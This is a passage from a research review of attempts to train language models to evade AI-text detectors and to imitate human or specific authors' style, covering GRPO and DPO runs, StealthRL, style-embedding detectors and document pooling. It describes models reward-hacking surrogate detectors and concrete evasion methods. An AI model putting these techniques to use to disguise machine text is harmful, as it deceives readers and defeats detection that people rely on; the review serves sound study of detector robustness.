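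Other flawed rewards did no clear harm. A reward that lacked one access rule often gave scores that were far too low, but it usually ranked explanations in the right order, and GRPO depends mostly on that order. A language-model judge worked about as well as the true score in the one run that used it, but it only had to identify which details an explanation cited, a much narrower task than grading a medical answer.

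When the researchers repeated the padding experiment ten times with different software and models, the true score was lower than in the control runs every time, and clearly so in seven. But the drop was smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with an average of about 0.22 in the original runs. They tested several explanations for the difference, and none accounted for it. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

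A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't show how reliable it will be in training. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, fine-tuned a small model to check mathematical answers. Fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers it recognised, among those a simpler program had rejected, from 49% to 62%. Yet a model trained with the improved checker scored 55.6% on mathematics tests, compared with 57.3% for one trained with the original checker. Some fine-tuned checkers were easier to exploit. Empty characters or garbled text could fool checkers that wrote out their reasoning, while those that gave a direct verdict were more resistant.

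### What carries over to prose

Text has no close equivalent of faint noise. Apart from tricks with invisible characters, every edit is visible to a reader, and adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. This makes it harder to define the small changes that a robust authorship classifier should withstand. A researcher could train a classifier to resist particular edits, such as swapping synonyms, but it might still be vulnerable to others. However, readers do miss changes in frequency, such as a few extra uses of "upon" spread over several pages.

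Fragile features are also harder to dismiss as distractions in writing than in images. Someone who wants a picture of a cat has no use for patterns that nobody can see, but a novelist's rate of "upon" is part of the novelist's style whether or not readers notice it. A classifier that ignored every easily edited habit would lose some of the best evidence of authorship. A model that raises its rate of "upon" from 0.5 to the novelist's 3 per thousand words has learned part of that style, and it starts exploiting the classifier when it goes past 3.

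This gives style imitation an advantage over training on human preferences. Reward models have no known score for a perfect answer, so researchers can't tell from a rising score when quality has started to fall. When imitating an author, they can score chapters by that author that the classifier wasn't trained on. A sensible place to stop training is when the model's text matches those scores, since text that scores well above them has overshot. Text that matches them may still have the wrong mixture of habits, as the repeated "upon" showed.

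Irrelevant features are likely to cause a different failure in language models. The robot couldn't correct the difference the discriminator had found, because it couldn't choose where the blocks started. A language model controls every word, so if a classifier recognises a novelist by characters' names or an old edition's spelling, the model can copy those and earn a high reward. The test with the extra demonstrations still applies. If a discriminator rejects genuine passages from a book it hasn't trained on, it has probably memorised the training passages instead of learning the author's style.

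No program can calculate how much a passage sounds like a particular author, so Arunkumar and colleagues' exact measurement can't be repeated for style. The comparison with and without a rubric is easier to adapt. Readers with a checklist of an author's habits might prefer a passage that contains all of them, while readers who know the author's books but have no checklist might find it overdone.

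## A model trained to pass one AI-text detector, and base models that pass without training

Passing an AI-text detector should be easier than passing as a particular author, because any human style will do. In *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026) trained a small language model with one fixed detector's score as its reward. The detector classified 1 of 66 texts as human before training and 65 of 66 afterwards. The texts also became shorter, plainer and more repetitive.

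Tommasel and Rodriguez entered the Voight-Kampff task, a yearly competition named after the test for replicants in *Blade Runner*. According to *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), it began in 2024 as the successor to a series of authorship verification contests. Some teams build detectors, and others use language models to write texts that might pass as human. The second group can't see the detectors in advance, so Tommasel and Rodriguez trained against a substitute. They based it on mdok, one of the best detectors from the 2025 contest, but used a smaller network. The substitute had an F-measure of 99% on validation texts from that contest.

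### Ten attempts and one attempt

The model was Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, in the version that its developer, Meta, had already trained to follow instructions. Tommasel and Rodriguez used GRPO, and the reward for each text was

reward = 1 − detector's estimate that a machine wrote the text

The reward didn't depend on accuracy or relevance, so only the KL penalty discouraged the model from drifting into nonsense.

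The 98.5% success rate (65 of 66) also depended on how the researchers chose the texts. The model could write up to ten versions for each prompt. The program stopped when the detector put the chance of machine authorship below 20%, and otherwise kept the version with the lowest score. The detector that guided the training therefore also selected the test texts. With only one attempt per prompt, 39 of the 66 texts (59.1%) passed, which is a better measure of how much the training changed the model. The change is still large, since the untrained model passed only once and apparently had ten attempts too.

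The same comparison for a second trained model suggests that some prompts were much harder than others. Tommasel and Rodriguez trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for this model and left its original weights unchanged. With one attempt, it passed 30.3% of the time. If every attempt at every prompt had that chance of passing, at least one of ten attempts would pass 1 − 0.697¹⁰ ≈ 97% of the time, which is 64 texts out of 66. The actual number was 53, so this model probably failed almost every time on some prompts.

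The 59.1% is also uncertain because it comes from only 66 texts, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 47% to 70%. The model may also have seen the test prompts during training. Tommasel and Rodriguez trained on prompts from the 2024, 2025 and 2026 competitions, and Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, count 66 topics across those three years. If the 66 test texts were written from those same topics, the success rate on new prompts could be lower.

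### Shorter texts with fewer different words

The table compares the untrained model with the three trained versions that passed more than half the time. The figures are for texts chosen from up to ten attempts.

| | Before training | All weights, light KL penalty | All weights, heavier KL penalty | Adapter, no KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts that passed, of 66 | 1 | 65 | 53 | 53 |
| Words per text | 551 | 374 | 434 | 559 |
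| Different words as a share of all words | 48% | 41% | 33% | 38% |
| Repetition of three-word sequences | 4% | 11% | 21% | 11% |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 12.8 | 12.2 | 11.5 | 10.1 |

The most successful model lost more vocabulary than the drop in its share of different words, from 48% to 41%, suggests. Its texts became a third shorter, which should have raised the share, because shorter texts normally repeat fewer words. The average text went from about 263 different words to about 155. The increase in repetition is also more striking in a shorter text.

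The model's simplification only partly matched the "dumbing down" that the amateur writers described, in which they shortened both their words and their sentences. Its average sentence length, calculated by dividing words by sentences, grew from about 25 words before training to 27 after it. The readability grade still fell slightly, so the words must have become shorter.

The last two columns show a real case of different writing getting the same result from a classifier. Both models passed 53 times. The adapter model wrote texts of the original length in much simpler language, while the other model wrote shorter texts and repeated itself about twice as often, so shortening the texts wasn't necessary to pass the detector.

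When Tommasel and Rodriguez trained all the weights without a KL penalty, the model produced the same tokens over and over, and they left that version out of the comparison. A light penalty prevented this. A heavier penalty gave the most repetitive texts in the comparison, although it should have kept the model closer to its original habits. They report only one training run for each setting, so this may have been chance. Still, the more repetitive model passed less often, so the detector wasn't rewarding repetition alone.

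With the adapter, even the light penalty removed most of the effect. Only 6 of 66 texts passed, and none did with the heavier penalty. Training the adapter's small set of extra weights apparently couldn't make texts pass the detector while keeping the model close to the original.

In the most successful run, the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next words, fell sharply after about five passes through the training data. The drop means the model had settled into a narrow way of writing, and its texts also became much shorter at the same time. Tommasel and Rodriguez conclude that the model found "specific generation regimes that exploit the surrogate detector".

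That is probably right, but their table has no row for human texts, so it shows how much the writing changed but not whether it moved towards or away from human writing. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) argues that measures of style transfer often miss this distinction. A smaller vocabulary might even be a step towards human writing. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of news texts in which people used more varied grammar than language models but less varied vocabulary. It's harder to see why human writers would repeat three-word sequences more than twice as often as the original model. Still, nobody measured this on human texts written to the same prompts, and no human readers judged the results.

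### Sixth and seventh place

The competition tested the texts on detectors that Tommasel and Rodriguez hadn't used. Lower scores were better. The model with all its weights trained scored 0.320 and came sixth, and the adapter model scored 0.338 and came seventh. The top five entries scored between 0.144 and 0.308 and all came from Galat and Rizoiu's team, which had prompted existing models instead of training one. The three entries after the adapter model scored between 0.462 and 0.926.

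Most of the extra success from training all the weights seems to have been specific to the training detector. The model with all its weights trained passed that detector 98.5% of the time, compared with 80.3% for the other trained model. With a single attempt, the rates were 59.1% and 30.3%. In the competition, their scores differed by only 0.018.

It is less clear how much of the overall improvement carried over. Nobody entered the untrained Llama model with the same prompts, so there is no starting score to compare with 0.320. The winning team used more capable models, such as Anthropic's Claude, so a three-billion-parameter model that finished just behind them may have gained something from its training. Tommasel and Rodriguez say only that the advantage didn't fully transfer, and suggest training against several detectors.

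### Two detectors in training, two held out

In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to paraphrase machine-written text, rewarding it mainly for evading two detectors and partly for keeping the meaning. One detector was a RoBERTa classifier trained on examples. The other, Fast-DetectGPT, measures how predictable the words are to a language model. They held out two more detectors, Binoculars and MAGE, for the test. The test used about 15,000 human texts and 15,000 machine texts, and the model had one attempt at each.

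The table gives the AUROC, for which 50% is guessing.

| Detector | Used in training? | Original machine text | Ordinary paraphrase | StealthRL paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | yes | 80.6% | 77.8% | 69.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | yes | 66.1% | 58.8% | 8.9% |
| Binoculars | no | 70.5% | 59.3% | 5.5% |
| MAGE | no | 98.3% | 97.3% | 89.1% |
| Average | | 78.9% | 73.3% | 43.2% |

No single detector scored near 50%, the level at which paraphrases and human writing would be indistinguishable, even though the average was 43.2%. Two detectors still recognised the paraphrases more often than not. The other two nearly always ranked them as more human than texts by real people. Binoculars did so in about 94% of pairings.

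Binoculars was held out, but its result is weak evidence that training against two detectors taught the model to evade detectors in general. Like Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to language models, so a model that learned to pass one by choosing unexpected words would probably pass the other. MAGE, a classifier trained on examples from many sources, was much less affected.

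Ranganath and Ramesh also set each detector's threshold so that it would wrongly flag only 1% of human texts, as a university might want. At that threshold, MAGE caught 84.3% of the original machine texts but only 8.9% of the paraphrases, so it would have been of little use to a university. It still ranked a paraphrase as more machine-like than a human text in 89% of pairings, which shows that the paraphrases still differed from human writing.

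The unexpected words show up in perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. If p is the probability that the model gives to each word in turn,

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

The original texts had a perplexity of 27, meaning that the model scoring them was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely words. Ordinary paraphrases had a perplexity of 25 and the StealthRL paraphrases 149. Ranganath and Ramesh don't give a figure for the human texts, but the more than fivefold increase fits the detectors' results, which suggests that StealthRL made its paraphrases much less predictable than human writing.

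Some of StealthRL's printed paraphrases are readable. "The global economy faces several interconnected challenges" became "Several intertwined challenges confront the global economy", which is less common wording but hardly more human. On average, its paraphrases were worse than the printed examples. A language-model judge rated their writing 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for ordinary paraphrases, and their similarity in meaning to the originals 2.6, compared with 4.1. A separate program estimated the probability that the original and the paraphrase implied each other, which averaged 32% for StealthRL's paraphrases and 97% for ordinary ones.

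Adding a second detector to the reward therefore didn't prevent the problem. It may have hidden it, since a reader who saw only the average AUROC would have thought the imitation nearly perfect. The improvement also had limits. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried the released StealthRL model on two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, and it had no worthwhile success on either.

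### A detector reward that improved the text

The evidence is mixed. In *Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?*, Zheng (2026) trained a model to rewrite machine-written Chinese text and found that using a detector's score in training improved the writing. Most of the training used 436,000 pairs of texts, each consisting of a human-written text and a language model's rewrite of it. The model learned to recover the human version from the rewrite. After a first phase of training, Zheng added a small reward from a fixed detector.

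To see what the reward contributed, Zheng trained another version without it. At the strongest rewriting setting tested, 92.4% of this version's texts passed the training detector, compared with 94.6% for the version trained with the reward. At a milder setting, the version without the reward passed more often, at 89.4% compared with 79.7%. At the strongest setting, three held-out detectors gave the two versions almost the same scores.

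The text, however, was worse without the reward. Its perplexity was 26.1, compared with 21.2 with the reward. Human texts scored 16.5 and the original machine texts 10.7, so both versions overshot the human level, but the version trained with the reward was closer to it. That version also kept slightly more of the original meaning. Zheng concludes that the reward discouraged the model from distorting the content to pass the detector.

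Zheng trained the main model for 100,000 steps and the comparison versions for 60,000. The extra training probably explains little of the difference in perplexity, because another comparison version, trained with the reward but only on social media posts, had a perplexity of 22.5.

More seriously, the detector also influenced the version without the reward. Zheng had used the same detector to choose the training pairs, keeping a pair only if the detector classified both the human text and the machine text correctly with high confidence. Both versions therefore learned from pairs selected with this detector, which could be why removing the reward barely affected how often the texts passed.

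Four native Chinese speakers also rated rewrites of 100 texts. They rated the stronger setting as more human than the milder one (3.96 vs. 3.54 out of 5) but less faithful to the content (3.68 vs. 4.08). They didn't compare versions with and without the reward, so the only evidence that the reward improved the text is from automatic measures.

Even so, the result is a useful counterexample. Tommasel and Rodriguez's model learned only from the detector, so training rewarded all high-scoring text equally. Zheng's model had a human text as its target in every example, and the detector had a minor role. Training on a detector's score may do less damage, and perhaps some good, when human examples already determine most of what the model learns.

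### Base models already read as human

All of these experiments used models trained to follow instructions. Developers first train such a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of mostly human text, which produces a base model. They then train it on instructions, good answers and people's preferences, which is called post-training. A base model doesn't reliably answer questions, but it can continue a passage.

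Xu and colleagues gave base models and their instruction-trained versions the first sentence of a passage and asked two commercial detectors about the continuations. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 and first sentences by human writers, these were the average probabilities of human authorship:

| | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| After instruction training | 30.3% | 17.1% |

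A machine wrote all of these continuations, and nobody had trained the base model to pass a detector. Xu and colleagues found similar gaps with a Qwen model and with machine-written first sentences. They then trained the instruction-trained models further to predict the next word in ordinary educational web pages. The models' output regained much of its lost human-likeness, again without any detector in the training.

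*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison of base models and their post-trained versions. Both continued the openings of human-written abstracts, stories, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles, at about the same length as the originals. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations as machine-written but only 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively.

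Part of this gap came from the prompts. The base models received plain text to continue, while the post-trained models received a chat-style request. When Anand and colleagues gave three pairs of models the same plain text, post-training still raised the rate of flagged texts by 51 percentage points for Llama, 31 for Qwen and 90 for Gemma. The researchers had also discarded the base models' incoherent outputs, so the base models' lower rates weren't simply due to gibberish passing as human writing.

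Detectors can be wrong in the same direction, so it matters that other measures agree. Anand and colleagues checked how much of each text also appears word for word in a huge collection of writing from before 2023. For each of the N words in a text, they found the length ℓ of the longest run of words starting there that occurs somewhere in the collection, and took the average:

overlap = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N) / N

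If the collection contains "the cat sat on" and "on Mars", but not "sat on Mars", then the longest matching runs starting at each word of "the cat sat on Mars" are 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1 words long, and their average gives an overlap of 2.4. In all five kinds of writing, human texts had the highest overlap, followed by base models and then post-trained models. The human texts had an advantage, since some of them may be in the collection, and base models may score well partly by reproducing memorised passages. Still, the detectors ranked the three groups in the same order.

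*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) measured how far apart human and machine texts were along several dimensions of style, without using detectors. In English, the model closest to human writing overall was a base version of Llama 3.1. In another model, instruction training left informational genres roughly where they were but moved fiction further towards its stylistic extreme.

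Base models can pass a detector without writing well. A language-model judge preferred the post-trained continuations to the base models' in 94% of comparisons for fluency and 97% for relevance, counting each tie as half a win. Human judges agreed in a small check.

### Where the machine style comes from

Anand and colleagues also looked for the effect of post-training inside the models. A model represents each word as a list of numbers. They averaged these lists separately over a post-trained model's texts and its base model's texts, then subtracted one average from the other. When they cancelled this difference while the post-trained model was writing, the share of its texts that Pangram flagged fell by 73 to 98 percentage points in seven of eleven models. Cancelling random patterns in four of those models changed the share by less than two points. With the difference cancelled, the texts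 lost some fluency but stayed much more relevant than the base models' texts.

This is fairly direct evidence that a large part of the machine style comes from post-training, at least in those models. The effect on Pangram is somewhat inflated, because the researchers used Pangram to choose where in the model to intervene, and other detectors showed smaller drops. On OLMo-3 and Tulu-3, the intervention reduced the share of flagged texts by only about six percentage points, possibly because post-training changed those models in a more complicated way. The experiment also can't identify which part of post-training is responsible, because the finished model combines the effects of example answers, preference ratings, safety rules and formatting conventions.

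Post-training doesn't always add the habits that people associate with AI, either. Many readers take em dashes as a sign of machine writing. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted them in essays by Llama 3.1 and found four in about 8,200 words from the base model and none in about 9,200 words from the instruction-trained version. Four is a small count, but if the rate had stayed the same, the chance of seeing none would be only about 1%. Machine style therefore varies between models, depending on which habits post-training strengthens and which it suppresses.

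### What a reward for "human" may be rewarding

Most machine text that people encounter comes from post-trained models, so detector builders have good reason to train on it. A detector can do very well on such text by learning to recognise post-training, without learning what distinguishes machine text from human text in general. Its "human" score then partly measures whether a text lacks the signs of post-training. An assistant model trained against such a detector can earn a higher reward by dropping its assistant habits, even if it learns nothing new about how people write.

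This would probably be easy to learn. The model wrote like a base model before its post-training, and Xu and colleagues' experiment with web pages suggests that much of the earlier behaviour is still recoverable. Zheng's training pairs may teach something similar. Each pair matched a human text with an instruction-trained model's rewrite of it, so learning to reverse the rewriting meant learning to remove that model's habits. If so, the detector's reward would add little, because the pairs would already have taught most of what it rewarded.

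A model that moved back towards its base model would write somewhat more like a human, not just exploit the detector, because base models are closer to human writing on measures that have nothing to do with detectors. But its style would resemble the average of its original training text, not any one person's writing. It might also lose the ability to stay on the subject, which a detector's score doesn't measure.

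Tommasel and Rodriguez's model may not have taken this route. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* cites research linking training on human preferences to more uniform text, so undoing that training should have made the writing more varied. Instead, the model's vocabulary shrank and it repeated itself more. The KL penalty may have discouraged a return to the base model, because it measured distance from the instruction-trained version. It penalized a step back towards ordinary prose as much as an equally large step towards nonsense. But removing the penalty produced repeated tokens rather than better prose, so the penalty can't have been the only obstacle.

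Tommasel and Rodriguez did not run the base version of Llama 3.2 through their detector. This would be a simple experiment, with prompts adapted to a model that only continues text. If the base model passed most of the time, the trained model could have earned much of its reward just by undoing post-training. They could also compare the two models' texts on vocabulary, repetition and sentence length to see whether training had made the model write more like the base model.

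The same comparison would help in training a model to write like a particular novelist. An instruction-trained model may score badly at first mainly because it sounds like an assistant, and its score may rise as soon as it loses that style. A base model continuing a page of the novelist's work doesn't start with that style. If the base model, without any reward, scores as well as the trained model, the training has mostly removed the assistant's style and taught the model little about the novelist's.

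## Text that passed the detectors but kept the machine's style

Rivera Soto and colleagues found that a detector comparing writing style can still recognise text from models trained to evade the kinds of detector in the previous section. Their study, a response to Nicks and colleagues, first appeared in 2025. A revised version appeared at the ICML conference in 2026 as *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*.

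### How far evasion carries over

Nicks and colleagues used DPO to train the base version of Llama 2 against one detector at a time, on continuations of web pages. For each detector, they tried three strengths of KL penalty and kept the model that evaded the detector best, provided it could still predict ordinary web text about as well as before.

The table gives AUROCs for six of the detectors. The last two columns are medians over the detectors each model was tested against, including the one used in training.

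| Trained against | That detector, before | After | Group median, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 84% | 63% | 80% | 65% |
| Log probability | 69% | 32% | 80% | 74% |
| DetectGPT | 81% | 47% | 80% | 53% |
| Originality | 99% | 62% | 75% | 62% |
| Winston | 53% | 20% | 75% | 78% |
| Sapling | 75% | 74% | 75% | 74% |

Evasion carried over well from some detectors and hardly at all from others. Training a model against Winston reduced that detector's performance to far below chance, but the group median rose slightly. Winston had performed close to chance from the start, as one might expect with a base model. The strength of the penalty also mattered a lot. With the weakest penalty, a model trained against the commercial detector GPTZero reduced GPTZero's AUROC to 6%, but a sample of the model's text wandered from brain imaging to lost British battalions.

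Nicks and colleagues suggest that a strong detector is hard to optimise against, and that training against it helps a model evade other detectors, because a strong detector relies on features that any accurate detector would use. Their evidence is thin, since it comes from the trend across five open-source detectors, after they left out DetectGPT as an outlier. DetectGPT's AUROC fell a long way, yet training against it gave the best transfer to other detectors.

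### Comparing a text with 100 examples

The style detector comes from Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations*. It uses a style embedding trained on comments by five million Reddit users, without any machine text. To turn it into a detector, the researchers supply some texts that they know a machine wrote. If f is the embedding, then

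score = similarity of f(new text) and f(machine examples)

and a high score suggests that a machine wrote the new text too. This works because machine text tends to cluster in one part of the embedding, while human text is spread widely.

In the revised study, the detector had 100 examples of the model's writing from before the evasion training, so it tested whether the trained model still wrote in the same way. Those examples gave it an advantage over a detector such as FastDetectGPT, which receives none. However, the examples might also share subjects or stock phrases with the test texts, and the detector could succeed by matching those.

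A semantic baseline helps to rule out overlap in subject as the explanation. It uses the same procedure and examples as the style detector, but replaces the style embedding with an embedding of meaning, which can exploit any such overlap. If it did as well as the style detector, style would not be needed to explain the result. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*, compared the two on a separate collection of machine text, with five examples each. The semantic embedding scored 62%, and the style embeddings scored between 84% and 96%. These figures are partial AUROCs, which count only thresholds with a false-alarm rate of at most 1% and give 50% for guessing.

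The baseline doesn't control for everything. For example, a style embedding may respond to length and formatting that an embedding of meaning ignores.

The detector also works when its examples come from a different model than the one that wrote the text. On text by Mistral-Nemo, it had a partial AUROC of 81% with that model's own examples and 75% or 76% with examples from either of two Qwen models. Rivera Soto and colleagues conclude that instruction-trained models largely share a style. That conclusion fits the evidence that post-training produces much of what detectors recognise.

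### One score fell and the other barely moved

In the first version of the study, the researchers trained Mistral-7B to reply to Reddit comments, following the method of Nicks and colleagues and using FastDetectGPT to guide the training. FastDetectGPT's AUROC fell from 72% to 18%, and the style detector's fell from 96% to 95%. In the revised version, FastDetectGPT's AUROC fell from 65% to 35%, and the style detector's fell from 97% to 96%.

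An AUROC near 100% can hide a lot of movement, so it helps to convert the figures into distances. If the scores of human and machine texts both follow normal curves of equal width, and the averages are d standard deviations apart, then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. FastDetectGPT's gap went from 0.54 to −0.54, a shift of about 1.1 standard deviations. The style detector's gap went from about 2.7 to 2.5. A shift of 1.1 would have taken the style detector from 97% to about 87%, so the ceiling isn't what kept its score high.

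Training did change the model's writing. One of the trained model's product reviews begins "Brilliant headphones! Purchased blue, vendor kindly offered alternative colors due to stock issues." The model had learned to leave out pronouns and articles, which makes each word harder to predict and so misleads a detector that measures predictability. Rivera Soto and colleagues say that the model's style stayed largely the same, but the AUROC supports only the narrower claim that the new text was still much closer to the model's old text than human writing usually is.

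### Why training against the style detector failed

The researchers then used the style detector itself as the guide. In the revised version, the style detector still scored 96% afterwards and the other three detectors scored between 64% and 66%, all close to their starting scores.

Rivera Soto and colleagues attribute this to the variety of human writing. One person may write only in capitals and another only in lower case, and a model can't move towards both at once. They argue that a model needs a particular author as its target.

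This isn't a good explanation, because the reward didn't require the model to resemble people in general. The style detector measures only similarity to the machine examples, so a model could score well by settling on one unusual style, such as always writing in capitals or never using them. Tommasel and Rodriguez's model similarly found a narrow way of writing that its detector accepted.

The training may have been too weak. DPO can reward only what the model already writes. If Mistral almost never replies in lower case, hardly any pairs will include a lower-case reply. The detector will then be scoring two replies in nearly the same style, and which one scores better may depend more on chance than on style.

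The results for the other detectors support this reading. When Nicks and colleagues trained against Sapling, Sapling's AUROC hardly changed, but Originality's fell from 99% to 79%, so the training had clearly changed the text. After training against the style detector, no detector's AUROC changed much. Nicks and colleagues define a strong detector as one that is hard to optimise against and where training against it also helps to evade other detectors. The style detector meets only the first criterion. A training run that barely altered the model would produce both results. Rivera Soto and colleagues also report only one strength of KL penalty, while Nicks and colleagues tried three.

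In the first version of the study, training against the style detector raised FastDetectGPT's AUROC from 72% to 82% and Binoculars' from 70% to 78%, although the accompanying text describes this as a decline. The model's text had evidently become more predictable, while the style detector stayed at 95%. Weak training can't fully explain that result, unless the text changed as a side effect of training on nearly random preferences.

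In a later experiment, *Beating the Style Detector*, Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 a fixed detector's score for its current draft and asked it to rewrite the draft to pass. The detector was a linear classifier on a style embedding from the same family. After 20 rounds, two of five texts had crossed to the human side, and all five were about ten times closer to the boundary than before. The sample was very small, and Claude was improving one text at a time instead of learning a new way of writing. Still, this detector was evidently easier to fool when the writer tried harder.

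Rivera Soto and colleagues could test the two explanations by checking whether the style score improved on the training prompts themselves. If it didn't, the optimisation failed before the variety of human writing could matter.

### Training on human news articles

In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection*, Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate human writing without using a detector's score. They paired BBC news articles with articles the model had written for the same headlines, then used DPO to train the model to prefer the human ones. In one version, they chose the pairs at random. In another, they chose the pairs that differed most on ten linguistic features, such as word length and vocabulary variety, that best separated human from machine text.

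The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 on news. The detector rows are F-measures averaged over the human and machine classes.

| | Before training | Random pairs | Pairs chosen by features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 99% | 33% | 38% |
| MAGE | 76% | 40% | 47% |
| RADAR | 94% | 79% | 58% |
| Overall linguistic separation | 0.763 | 0.764 | 0.714 |

A detector that gives every text the same label gets an F-measure of 33%, so Binoculars had become useless. The last row is Pillai's trace, which measures how well all the linguistic features together separate two groups, from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation). Training on random pairs did not change it.

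With two groups of equal size, Pillai's trace V converts to a distance D in standard deviations along the best combination of features:

V = D² / (D² + 4)

The distance was about 3.6 both before training and after training on random pairs, and about 3.2 after training on the chosen pairs. If the features vary roughly normally, a new linear classifier trained on the new texts would have an AUROC of about 99% in all three cases. But the F-measure of the researchers' linear classifier, which used the same kind of features, fell from 94% to 69% after training on random pairs. Its old boundary no longer separated the two groups well, even though they were about as far apart as before.

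Pedrotti and colleagues also list 18 individual features. After training on random pairs, Llama's text was further from the human articles than before on 13 of them, including word length, sentence length, and the shares of nouns and adjectives. With the chosen pairs, it was further away on nine and closer on nine. Human raters found the trained Llama's text somewhat easier to spot than the original's, though most raters performed close to chance and they rarely agreed.

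This result also bears on the claim that human writing is too varied to serve as a target. The training didn't close the gap even though BBC news is very uniform for human prose, with one publisher and a house style. So the short DPO run seems a more likely cause than conflicting human styles.

### Aiming at a particular author

The second system that Rivera Soto and colleagues built rewrites machine-written text in the style of a particular person, using examples of that person's writing. It was trained on Reddit comments and machine paraphrases of them. Given a paraphrase and other comments by the same person, it learned to recover the original comment. The researchers then trained a detector to recognise the system's output, and used DPO to favour rewrites that this detector classified as human. The detector learned the system's particular faults, but the researchers didn't keep retraining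 it as the system improved, so it was only partly like a discriminator.

None of the nine detectors, including three based on different style embeddings, did much better than guessing on single documents. The rewrites look quite unlike the telegraphic headphone review. One product review praises a blender that "makes smoothies to a perfect consistancy", misspelling included. On an embedding-based measure of similarity to the chosen author, the system scored 0.83, compared with 0.71 for TinyStyler, an earlier program for the same task. The system wasn't trained on that measure, so the gain is decent evidence that its rewrites match the author's style better. The score for two real comments by the same person would make the result more informative.

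The system's success doesn't prove that it needed to target a particular author. TinyStyler and a GPT model prompted with the same kind of examples also targeted a chosen author, but at least one detector, usually a style detector, still flagged their text, so targeting an author is evidently not enough. The system also became easier to detect without its final DPO stage. Testing whether a single author is necessary would require a missing comparison, with a system that has the same two stages but takes its examples from a mixture of people.

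Ameen, Rafat and Islam (2026), in *Who Can You Hide Behind?*, tried many more targets. They had Google's Gemini rewrite 991 machine-written answers in the styles of 55 named authors, with an excerpt from the author in each prompt, and scored the results with one commercial detector, QuillBot. The average score, where higher means more machine-like, fell from 67.9% to 11.2%, but scores varied widely with the author imitated. Every rewrite in the style of Haruki Murakami or the marketing writer Seth Godin scored 0%, while the averages were 61.4% for the journalist Fareed Zakaria and 52.3% for the physicist Brian Greene.

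Some of the low scores probably came from copying. Rewrites that took more than a fifth of their five-word sequences from the excerpt scored 1.5% on average, compared with 15.2% for those that took less than a twentieth. The rewrites were also about four times as long as the originals. Every rewrite had a target author, so the study can't show whether naming one helped.

Ameen and colleagues suggest that QuillBot may treat measured, explanatory prose as machine-like regardless of who wrote it. They didn't test this by scoring the imitated writers' own work. If Zakaria's real columns score around 60%, a faithful imitation should too, and a model rewarded for lowering the score would have to write less like Zakaria. Rewarding a model for sounding human can therefore conflict with rewarding it for sounding like a given author.

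Being close to an author isn't the same as being indistinguishable from people, either. Maier and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 one writing sample from each of 81 people, then compared the models' texts with another sample that the models hadn't seen. On a style embedding, two texts by the same person had an average similarity of 0.701. Drafts by an older model without a sample scored 0.498, and Claude's imitations scored 0.643, so

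share of the gap closed = (0.643 − 0.498) / (0.701 − 0.498) ≈ 71%

GPT-5.5 closed slightly more of the gap. Yet a classifier using the same embedding, tested on people it hadn't seen in training, separated the imitations from human writing with AUROCs of 95% for Claude and 93% for GPT-5.5. It detected Claude's imitations by their style, but GPT-5.5's mostly by their length. Because an embedding has hundreds of dimensions, a text can move most of the way towards a person's writing while keeping a small offset that every imitation shares.

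### Pooling documents

A small, consistent offset becomes visible when a detector averages its scores over many documents. Averaging n independent scores leaves the gap between the human and machine averages unchanged but divides the random variation by √n. In standard deviations, the gap grows from d to d√n, so

AUROC = Φ(d√n / √2)

Suppose the gap on one document is 0.3 standard deviations, which few people would notice.

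| Documents averaged | AUROC | Machine batches caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 2% |
| 5 | 68% | 5% |
| 10 | 75% | 8% |
| 25 | 86% | 20% |
| 50 | 93% | 42% |
| 100 | 98% | 75% |

The last column matters most to anyone who might accuse a real person. With false alarms limited to 1%, the detector would miss more than half of the machine-written batches, despite its AUROC of 93%.

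In tests by Rivera Soto and colleagues, the rewriting system became detectable with about five blog posts or more than 50 Reddit comments. In a further test, which used text from newer models and averaged ten documents, the best detector's partial AUROC was 98% on blogs, 68% on Reddit and 62% on Amazon reviews. Without the rewriting, ten documents were enough for a perfect score on all three.

The researchers attribute the difference to the system's training on informal Reddit comments, which prepared it poorly for blogs. The machine-written blog posts were also longer, at about 104 tokens compared with 58 for the Reddit comments, so each gave the detector more text. But five blog posts contain about 520 tokens and 50 comments about 2,900, so length explains only part of the difference. The system also struggled with student essays. When it rewrote whole essays, three paragraphs were enough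 for perfect detection. Another way of applying it was harder to detect, with a partial AUROC of 74% from five paragraphs.

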